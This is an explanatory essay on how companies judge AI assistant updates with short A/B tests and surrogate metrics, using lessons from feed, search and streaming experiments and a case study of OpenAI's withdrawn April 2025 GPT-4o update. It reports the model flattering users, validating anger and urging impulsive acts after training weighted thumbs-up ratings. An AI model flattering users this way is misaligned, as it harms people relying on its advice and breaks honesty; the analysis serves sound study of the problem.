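# Testing the long-run effects of AI assistant updates, with lessons from recommender experiments

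## How a change is judged before its long-run effects are known

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. The companies that run assistants repeatedly release model updates, which replace the old model with a newly trained one for all users, often under the same product name. An update may improve the assistant's arithmetic or make its code tidier, but it may also change how warm the assistant is, how long its answers run and how readily it agrees. Some effects of these changes on people who use the assistant every day may take months to appear, but the company has only days or weeks to decide whether to launch the update.

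Short-term ratings and engagement data are available quickly. Short-term ratings are feedback that users give during or just after a conversation, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a choice between two answers. Engagement is how much people use the product, counted in messages, sessions, return visits or active days. Evidence on user outcomes, such as whether people learn, make better decisions or have good relationships, arrives slowly if anyone collects it at all. Engagement is a poor substitute for this evidence, since a student who has the assistant do his homework every evening is highly engaged but may learn little.

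Companies that run feeds and search engines met an earlier form of this problem, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The A/B test

The basic tool is the A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two or more versions of a product. In the simplest form, group A keeps the existing system and group B gets the same system with one change. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this design from practice at Microsoft. Because assignment is random, holidays, news events and rival launches affect both groups alike, and both contain heavy and light users in similar proportions. A difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the change. If a company instead launched an update to everyone, it could not tell whether a shift in its figures came from the update or from something else, such as the start of the school term.

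The test measures a change's effect while the test is running. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper from Google, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) distinguish this short-term effect from the long-term one, which they define as the final impact once the product has fully launched and users have changed their behaviour in response.

A change's early effect can differ greatly from its later one. In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button at the top of its news homepage with a button that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The gain on the button then shrank rapidly day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that the extra clicks came from confused people who expected the button to do what it had always done, and who pressed it again or tried the one next to it to see if it still worked. Microsoft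 stopped the test midway. A response to something new that fades with time is called a novelty effect. In the opposite case, a primacy effect, use grows as people get used to the change. Giving an assistant a new tone of voice could plausibly produce either effect.

Companies usually launch changes gradually, which gives them more time to observe the effects. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year and that the average one took four steps to reach all users, at about six days a step. After the launch, a company can also keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months so it can be compared with everyone else. LinkedIn held back a small share of users (5%, say), usually for more than a month, to learn whether the effect measured earlier would last.

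A small holdout lets most users have the new version, but it makes the measured difference between versions less precise. If a share q of users has the new version, the variance of that difference is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), which is smallest at an even split. With 5% held out, the variance is a little over five times as large as with 50%, so a small, slow harm can go undetected.

*Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes a broader kind of holdout as frequent practice, in which a long-running group never receives new features. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the changes in the period, so a company that had shipped five updates could not tell which of them caused the harm. On a social network, users in the holdout also dilute their contacts' experience of the new features. That should matter less for an assistant,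 because most conversations involve only one person.

A post-period tests whether the product has changed its users. After the experiment, all groups get the same version, so any remaining difference between them lies in the users. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a similar design, which they credit to Hohnhold, O'Brien and their co-author. One group stays on the old version, a second has the new one from the start, and a third switches to the new one halfway through. In the second half, the last two groups use the same version and differ only in how long they have had it. If the group that got it earlier comes back less often, something its users learned in the first half is keeping them away.

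### From seven days to six months

A product team may have to decide on a change within days, before it can measure the long-run effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of this problem, drawing on a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A company changes its ranking algorithm, the program that decides which posts or results a user sees first. It has seven days of A/B test data on clicks, likes, comments, reshares and return visits, and must use that data to predict how the change will affect daily active users six months later.

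Companies can seldom wait to see a change's long-run effects before judging it. By the workshop's count, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts from three days to three months. But these companies care about quarterly or annual results.

Sigerson and colleagues say only that "a similar problem may exist for chatbots", where the change would be to the language model or the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before each conversation) rather than to the ranking. Nearly all the public evidence they cite comes from feeds, search, streaming, advertising and travel booking, so any lessons for assistants are drawn by analogy.

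Companies usually use early measurements in place of long-run outcomes. A proxy metric is a single quantity measured early that may help predict a later outcome, such as the thumbs-up rate in week one. When a company judges a change by one or more proxy metrics instead of the long-run outcome, those metrics are its surrogate. The simplest surrogate is an autosurrogate, the early value of the long-run metric itself. For example, a company might use active days in week one, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, in place of active days in month six. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Netflix that predicted a metric's average over 63 days from its first 14 daily values. A regression on earlier data gave each of the 14 days a weight, and the weighted sum of a member's daily values gave the prediction for that member.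 The difference between the groups' average predictions was the estimated long-term effect.

A surrogate index extends this to many unlike proxies. The standard account is that of Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, four academic researchers whose examples are mostly schooling and job training. Write Y for the long-run outcome, S for the early proxy metrics and X for what the company knew about each user before the test. The index is the average long-run outcome among people with given early values and given characteristics:

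h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The calculation needs two sets of data. The older set has S, X and Y, because enough time has passed for Y to come in, and from it the analyst estimates h. The new experiment has S, X and the group each user belongs to, but no Y yet. The analyst computes h for every user in the experiment and takes

estimated long-run effect = (mean of h in group B) − (mean of h in group A)

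If h is a straight-line function of a single proxy, the estimated long-run effect is the change's effect on the proxy multiplied by the coefficient that links the proxy to the outcome in the older data.

The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that was already known to have raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years (36 quarters). They hid that result and estimated h from people in three other places. Over the first six quarters, the programme raised employment by an average of 11.7 points, nearly double the nine-year average, because its effect was large at first and then declined. A surrogate index built from employment, earnings and welfare receipt in those same six quarters gave a nine-year estimate of 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data it gave 1.1, so the early window has to be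 long enough.

### When such a forecast is right

Random assignment guarantees that the effect on S is real. Getting from there to Y takes three further conditions.

The change must act on Y only through S. In an example from Athey and colleagues, an educational programme may raise later wages through mathematical, verbal and social skills. An analyst who records only the mathematics score will miss the effects through verbal and social skills. This is the main argument for using several proxies.

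The short-term measure (S) and the long-run outcome (Y) must share no hidden cause. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service whose subscribers differ in how much free time they have. A subscriber with many free evenings watches more this month and is also more likely to keep paying. Older data will therefore show a strong link between viewing and retention, the share of users who stay, but part of that link is due to free time. A new feature that gets people to watch more doesn't give them more free time, so the surrogate index overestimates how much the extra viewing improves retention. The paper also describes a worse case, in which a change might greatly increase viewing among people who were never going to cancel and slightly reduce it among people close to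 cancelling. Total viewing then goes up while retention goes down.

The old relation between S and Y must also still hold for the new change. Athey and colleagues give the example of an analyst who learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. That relation fails for a clickbait advertisement, which gets the clicks without the purchases. A participant in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues gave another example. Engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments, so a team starts sending notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60.

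Statisticians usually combine the first two conditions into one, called surrogacy, which means that once S and X are known, knowing which group a user was in adds nothing to the prediction of Y. They call the remaining condition comparability. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates the method using these two assumptions and a third, random assignment or a weaker substitute for it.

In an invented example, an assistant company tests an update that makes the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them without good reason. First-week approval, the share of rated replies that get a thumbs-up, rises by 1 percentage point. In the company's past data, each extra point of approval went with 0.4 points more retention at six months, so the company forecasts a gain of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points and launches the update. Over the following months, some users find out that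 the assistant praised a bad business plan or approved a wrong answer, and they stop relying on it. This loss of trust lowers retention by 0.7 points and does not show up in first-week approval. The true effect is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 points. This is a sign reversal, in which a change looks good early and proves harmful later, or the other way round.

Adding more users to the test would only have narrowed the margin of error around the wrong number, +0.4. Another proxy could have helped. If the company had also asked users in the first week how much they trusted the answers, and their trust had already dropped, the index could have picked up some of the 0.7. But trust may not have dropped by then, since people need time to discover that the advice was bad.

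The week's data cannot show how large an unseen effect a company should allow for. In the example, the forecast keeps its sign as long as the hidden loss stays below 0.4 points. Athey and colleagues prove that random assignment, surrogacy and comparability together have no testable implications in the two data sets that the method uses. If surrogacy may fail and nobody can limit the size of the direct effect, the data are consistent with any true effect on an outcome without natural limits. A yes-or-no outcome such as retention does allow some limits. Testing surrogacy requires an experiment in which someone waited to measure Y. The workshop participants also concluded from practice that a company cannot validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments.

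A permanent model update keeps affecting users after the test ends, whereas the textbook treatment, such as a course of job training, happens once. Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes to digital services among the open problems because such changes violate the classical surrogacy condition by definition. The new model is still answering questions in month five, and its effect on a user then cannot pass through the ratings he gave in week one. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) offers one workaround, a chain of forecasts in which the proxies from each interval predict those of the next, and the last proxies predict the outcome. This method still relies on patterns from the experimental period holding afterwards.

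The workshop participants thought that early results on their platforms rarely had the opposite sign from the long-run effect, except for a few kinds of change.

### How a company updates an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest public description of the process as it stood in May 2025. The company published it after withdrawing a ChatGPT update.

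OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training process scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

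OpenAI then runs offline evaluations, which test the candidate model on fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, without live users. It treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model is. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, and at that time they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. If all the results look good, OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns before launching it.

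In terms of the platforms' standard problem, the list contains several kinds of proxy but no measurement of users months later. Frequent updates make such a measurement difficult to add. In the year after launching GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a six-month trial of one update would have overlapped with the next two. Each update also combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately, and adjustments that look harmless individually may cause harm together.

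### One rating as target and test

Developers can use feedback such as a thumbs-up both to train an update and to judge it. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in the update it later withdrew, and the same kind of feedback was among the standard metrics in its A/B tests. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart reaction. They used this predictor both as an "offline evaluator" of new assistant models and as a reward signal in training them, then judged the resulting assistants in a live test by the rate of heart reactions.

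Using ratings this way is reasonable because they come from the people who use the product, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The live test also adds information. Training relies on predicted ratings for a limited set of prompts, and real users with new questions might not have responded as predicted. When the rate of positive ratings rises in an A/B test, the company learns that training had the intended effect on ratings.

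The target may also stop measuring what it used to measure. Past users probably gave a thumbs-up largely because a reply had helped them, and people whom the assistant helps have a reason to return, so approval predicted retention in the older data. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever raises approval, and flattery can raise it as well as help can. If the model learns to flatter, approval rises but predicts retention less well, much as with the clickbait advertisement, and the older data become less useful as a guide the more strongly training optimises for the rating. An A/B test scored on that same rating would show a success whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering.

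## What long-running experiments on feeds and search found

Participants in a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that published work makes sign reversals look more common than they are, because a reversal is more interesting to read about than a test in which month two resembled week one. Google researchers have found that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same direction. At Microsoft, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other (*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, 2012). This definition of a reversal is strict because both effects must be statistically significant, so it excludes a gain that shrank to nothing or became a loss too small to detect.

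### When early results hold up

The most systematic figures come from Netflix, where Zhang and colleagues reanalysed 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in total. They classified each group as better, worse or not detectably different, once from the effect measured over 63 days and once from a forecast based on the first 14. The two classifications agreed about 95% of the time. The forecasts were right on average, and Netflix would never have launched a version that was significantly worse over the full 63 days by relying on them.

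The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the versions made no detectable difference over 63 days, so someone who declared every version useless without looking at any data would have agreed with the two-month verdict 79% of the time. (The published figures also don't quite fit together. The forecast found no detectable difference for about 86.5% of versions, and if both percentages describe the same versions, the verdicts must have differed for at least 7.5% of them.)

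Suppose two months of data would justify launching 100 versions. The two-week forecast would have identified 65 of them, but it would also have led to launching about 17 others that showed no significant gain over two months.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this loss is worth accepting. They estimate that a company would need about 53% more two-week tests to achieve the same total gains, and that cutting each test from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. That argument depends on a large supply of ideas and tests that take few resources, so it suits Netflix better than a company that releases an assistant update every ten weeks. Netflix's 63-day average was also fairly easy to forecast, since the first 14 days make up 22% of it.

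Results like these help explain why the workshop participants found the autosurrogate hard to beat. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They said an autosurrogate does badly when outcomes, such as travel bookings, are too rare to show up in a short test, or when early revenue may come at the expense of engagement. It also does badly with new products and radical changes to existing ones, which may include some assistant updates. Participants were still sceptical of elaborate surrogate indices, because the people who decide on launches want to know why a metric moved and lose trust if nobody can tell them.

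An effect can change greatly in size over time without changing sign. At Pinterest, a test of badges (the small counters on an app's icon) initially raised daily active users by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. At YouTube, more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of daily viewers, and the effect grew over more than four months. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half its final effect on daily use.

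Optimising a feed for engagement does not usually reduce engagement in the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier workshop at which several platforms described long experiments with feeds sorted mainly by time instead of predicted engagement. Users with these feeds spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the difference lasted for months or years. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In tests in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

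### Quality, monetisation and pricing

The participants in the later workshop said reversals are more common with changes to content quality or relevance, "hyper monetization" in games, and some pricing tests.

The pricing cases have little to do with users changing their minds. Airbnb found that a pricing test can get the direction of an effect wrong because the best price for a night depends on how many days remain before the stay. A rule that keeps the price high until the last week may lose early bookings immediately and make up for them only later. In games, a company can raise revenue quickly by pressing players harder to pay, then lose more revenue as players leave.

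The quality cases are closer to the problem with assistants. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality metric as a score for an item that is the same for every viewer and for which either higher or lower is clearly better, such as a spam score or an informativeness rating. Many of their participants had found that quality tends to fall as predicted engagement rises. A 2019 Facebook analysis, for example, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system.

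Facebook tested the effect of removing some of these quality scores from the feed's ranking formula for a random group of users. Switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the biggest effects. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions (the number of posts shown to them) up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book by Horwitz, and they do not give the size of the later decline.

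YouTube made the opposite change and lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In another Facebook experiment, described by Sigerson and colleagues, the company stopped sending notifications it judged irrelevant to the user. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

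In these three experiments, the early and late measures were of roughly the same kind, so an autosurrogate would have predicted the wrong sign for the long-run effect. The sign changed at very different times. A three-month test would have detected the change at YouTube. At Facebook, the change came between one month and two years after the company removed the quality terms, so even a test as long as Netflix's 63 days might have missed it.

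Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had a related problem with its choice of metric. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some users very poor search results during an experiment. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become worse by comparison. To see where the extra queries came from, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total into three factors:

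queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't help in judging a change. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling. Kohavi and colleagues therefore treat sessions per user as the key metric to raise, since satisfied people come back more often. Messages per conversation with an assistant can be misread in the same way as queries per session, because a user may write five more messages after a useless first answer.

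Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, studied how users responded when Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Earlier work had only shown that successful searches correlated with frequent use. In this experiment, users put more effort into rewording their queries for the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often. Although they could judge each set of results immediately, they changed how often they returned only after repeated disappointments.

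### How Google measured what users had learned

Search users who often see bad ads learn to ignore ads, which Google calls ads blindness, and those who see good ads learn to look at them, which it calls sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough to measure how users learn. If version B shows more ads than version A, the difference in clicks on any day combines the direct effect of the extra ads with the effect of what users have learned. The direct effect also changes with the season and with other updates to the system. Because the effect of learning is usually much smaller than the direct effect, even small changes in the direct effect can hide it. The Google team found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a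 statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

The experiment has three phases. In the pre-period, both groups get version A, to check that they behave alike. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group gets B and the other stays on A. In the post-period, both groups get the same version again, so a lower click rate in the group that had B shows what its members have learned.

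In an invented example, version B shows 10% more ads and at first gets 10% more clicks. In the post-period, group A clicks on 2.00% of the ads it sees and group B on 1.76%, which is 12% lower. If Google had kept version B, the early 10% gain would have turned into a loss of about 3%, since clicks would have ended up at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 times the original number.

A post-period gives no answer until the treatment is over. To follow the learning as it happened, the team added another group that also received version B, but drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of users who almost always had version A. On any given day, this group and the long-term B group saw the same version, and they differed only in what they were used to. The gap between them was the learning so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, the gap followed a curve of roughly this form:

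L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−rt))

L(t) is the learned change in users' readiness to click after t days, L∞ is the level at which it settles, and r is the speed of learning. A single value of r fitted all ten changes reasonably well, while L∞ depended on the quality of the ads users had seen.

Google acted on the results by changing its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking, and by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short test could have supported showing more ads, but Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut benefited both users and the business.

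Hohnhold and colleagues could use ad quality to predict user learning for a fairly wide range of changes, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to model. They also had very little data for a company of Google's size, because each data point took a study of about three months. The experiments tracked browser cookies, which people delete, so the results might have been peculiar to users who keep their cookies for months. The team thinks this is unlikely, partly because there would then be no reason for ad quality to predict the results so well.

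### Learning from experiments or from correlations

A company that can't run a long test for each change has to use older data to learn which early signs predict long-run results. It can compare users, and see whether those who gave more thumbs-ups in week one were still using the product in month six. Or it can compare past experiments, and see whether the changes that raised thumbs-ups in week one also raised use in month six. The workshop participants preferred to compare experiments whenever possible, because users who differ in their early behaviour also differ in other ways.

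An experiment at the internet radio service Pandora shows how misleading comparisons between users can be. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising or a large control group, and kept them there for 21 months from June 2014. The group with the most ads heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the fewest.

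Pandora listeners reacted slowly to more advertising. In the first months, a 1% rise in advertising reduced listening time by about 0.02%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off, and by the end of the experiment the reduction was 0.07%. A test of a month or two would have found the right sign but could have understated the effect by a factor of three. About 80% of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only 18% from people listening less on the days they used it. A later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users gave a similar result for listening, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*).

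Goli, Huang and colleagues then tried to estimate the same effect without using the random assignment, from data on 18 million listeners in the control group. Some of these listeners happened to hear more ads than others, and standard statistical methods are supposed to be able to estimate the effect from such differences.

| Method | Estimated change in listening time for one extra ad per hour |
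|---|---|
| Random assignment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Comparison using advertisers' demand for different ages and cities | −11.5% |

The more careful methods gave less accurate estimates. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person can hear the same ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour, so hearing fewer ads is both a cause and a result of heavy listening. For paid subscriptions, the correlations even had the wrong sign, implying that more ads led to fewer subscriptions. In the experiment, one extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a subscription by 0.14 percentage points, presumably because some of them paid to get rid of the ads.

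Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of advertising from correlations, whereas a surrogate index built by comparing users estimates the link between early and late behaviour, so their study was not strictly a test of a surrogate index. But both methods assume that the analyst has accounted for every important difference between users. That assumption failed at Pandora despite detailed records and millions of listeners.

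To learn from experiments, a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are proxies in its index, and many companies have too few. Chance can also make early and late effects look related. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, its early ratings and later use will both be high, even if the change did nothing. An analyst who randomly assigns users to pretend experiments with no change at all will still find that early and late "effects" are correlated. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so the same chance imbalance can't raise both.

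Past experiments also have to resemble the new one. Participants generally agreed that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking test. An assistant company would probably need long tests of earlier changes in tone before it could forecast the effects of a new one.

Despite these faults, surrogates learned from correlations can be useful. Participants from two organisations said their surrogates usually led to the same launch decisions as the true long-run outcomes. But they had few long experiments to check this against, so they could easily have missed exceptions.

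### How far the evidence goes

The belief that reversals are rare rests partly on experience that outsiders can't examine. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop. At least seven platforms run some tests of single features for three months or more, but few of the results become public. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says that his team "stumbled upon" a long-running group of Facebook users who saw no ads, which became the basis of a nine-year study. The quality cases come largely from leaked files, books and company blogs. The two workshop papers don't independently support these cases, since they share several authors and the later one takes the Facebook and YouTube figures from the earlier.

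Companies also choose which experiments to continue. Teams usually stop a routine test when its early effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that looks bad. They may therefore end a test of a change that loses users at first before it can win them back. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos would have looked like a failure if the test had stopped at three weeks. As a result, there is more long-run evidence about changes that looked good early, which are the relevant cases for a company worried about launching a harmful update. Teams also add improvements during many long tests, so the results can't be attributed to any one version.

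Nearly all these experiments measured how much people used the product or how much money it made. The finding that early and late results usually agree therefore applies to engagement and revenue, and it gives little reason to think that early engagement predicts whether users are better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

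### Is an assistant's tone an ordinary change?

If changes to an assistant's tone or agreeableness behave like most changes to a feed, a company that sees good results in the first two weeks can launch the update and expect the effect to stay positive. If they behave like changes in quality, those results are weak evidence of a long-run benefit and might even be a warning of long-run harm.

There is a reasonable case for treating a change in tone like any other change. Users notice tone in the first reply, and those who find it irritating can say so or leave. Much of it is a matter of taste, with no hidden defect to discover later. A friendlier assistant that gives the same correct answers may be a better product, and the feed experiments give no reason to expect people to turn against something because they enjoyed it at first. Any novelty or primacy effect would probably change the size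 of the benefit but not turn it into a harm.

Agreeableness looks more like quality than clickbait does. Both are rewarding immediately, and their harm shows up later, often after the company has stopped measuring. Early ratings may also fail to detect this harm. Many platforms survey a random sample of users about particular posts, but an assistant's thumbs-up ratings come only from users who choose to give them, usually before they have acted on the advice.

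Cunningham and colleagues' definition of quality suggests how to tell a change in quality from an ordinary change. Whether a reply is warm enough depends on the reader, but a rater could score whether it endorses a false claim without knowing who had asked. So it seems sensible to treat a change in warmth as ordinary as long as the content of the answers stays the same, and to treat a greater willingness to agree as a change in quality. But one round of training can alter both, so a company that meant to adjust only the warmth would have to check whether the assistant had also begun to approve of more bad plans.

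Long-run usage may reveal poor quality less reliably in assistants than in search. Bing's users came back less often because they could tell that their searches were failing. Someone who receives flattering advice about a quarrel with his sister may never learn that it was bad, and may go on trusting the assistant. His use of the product would then not fall even after two years, although the advice had harmed him.

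## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that flattered users, after users in an A/B test had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in a short post on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Journalists later interviewed employees about the decision to launch, and their account differs from OpenAI's on one important point.

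### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. At the time, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, 27 April, they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

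The updated model's flattery was easy to spot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

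OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it, apart from a post on X in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model's new "intelligence and personality". Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a later post in which Altman complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". If he was right that more than one update was at fault, the problem began before 24 April.

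### What changed in training

The update changed how the model used feedback from users, how it used its memory of earlier conversations, and how recent its data were. Each change, including the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

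A new reward signal can have this effect even if the old one remains as accurate as before. In an invented example, the model writes two replies to someone with a bad business plan. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings. The flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the frank reply wins:

frank: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

flattering: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

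If ratings make up half of the total, the frank reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70, so training makes flattery more likely. The flattering reply scores higher whenever ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total. Two changes that each increase the weight on ratings could look harmless when tested separately but together raise it above 37.5%.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much weight each signal received. It said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither account includes results for a model trained with one of the changes left out, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy.

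*OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a Decoder article citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had already shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on the users' choices. This may be one reason Altman found more than one version too sycophantic.

### What each review found

OpenAI put the update through the same four types of review as every candidate model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's views or mood back to them, but this research was not yet part of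 the launch process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The safety evaluations didn't stop the update either. Engineers had made many versions of the model, and only the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went on to live testing. But a model could praise an ordinary user's bad idea and still pass every test that could block a launch. OpenAI tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but mostly to track progress over time.

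Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some of them were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing.

In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's posts don't give the size of the test, its length or its results.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether to launch the model when its evaluation and A/B results were good but a few testers had subjective doubts. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

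Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees told them that one version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's posts do not report that the update raised return visits.

OpenAI's post describes only a vague warning from the testers, but the newspaper describes a fairly specific one. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off. The team thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem there without recording it as a formal test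 result. But if the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI received that more specific warning and overruled it.

The decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight, because a company that lets a few employees overrule its users based on taste will sometimes block good updates, and on feeds, good early results usually last. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so approval in the A/B test was weak evidence that the model had become more helpful. People also seem to like being flattered. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study in *Science* whose 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers about personal dilemmas and came away more convinced that they were right.

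### Would a longer test have caught it?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". This suggests that the A/B tests were too short. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI gave a different reason, that the A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy. If that is correct, OpenAI needed another measurement more than a longer test.

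The speed of the public reaction supports the second explanation. People were complaining by the first weekend, so a fault that took months to appear cannot have been the main problem.

The public objected quickly to the update, although people in the A/B test had seemed satisfied. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the loudest critics were ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may have been a small minority. If one user in 10,000 disliked the model enough to complain publicly, a test with 500,000 users would include 50 such people, too few to affect an average rating. Among 500 million users there would be 50,000, who could also compare screenshots and realise that ChatGPT was flattering everyone. Participants in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so they have no reason to think the praise is unusual.

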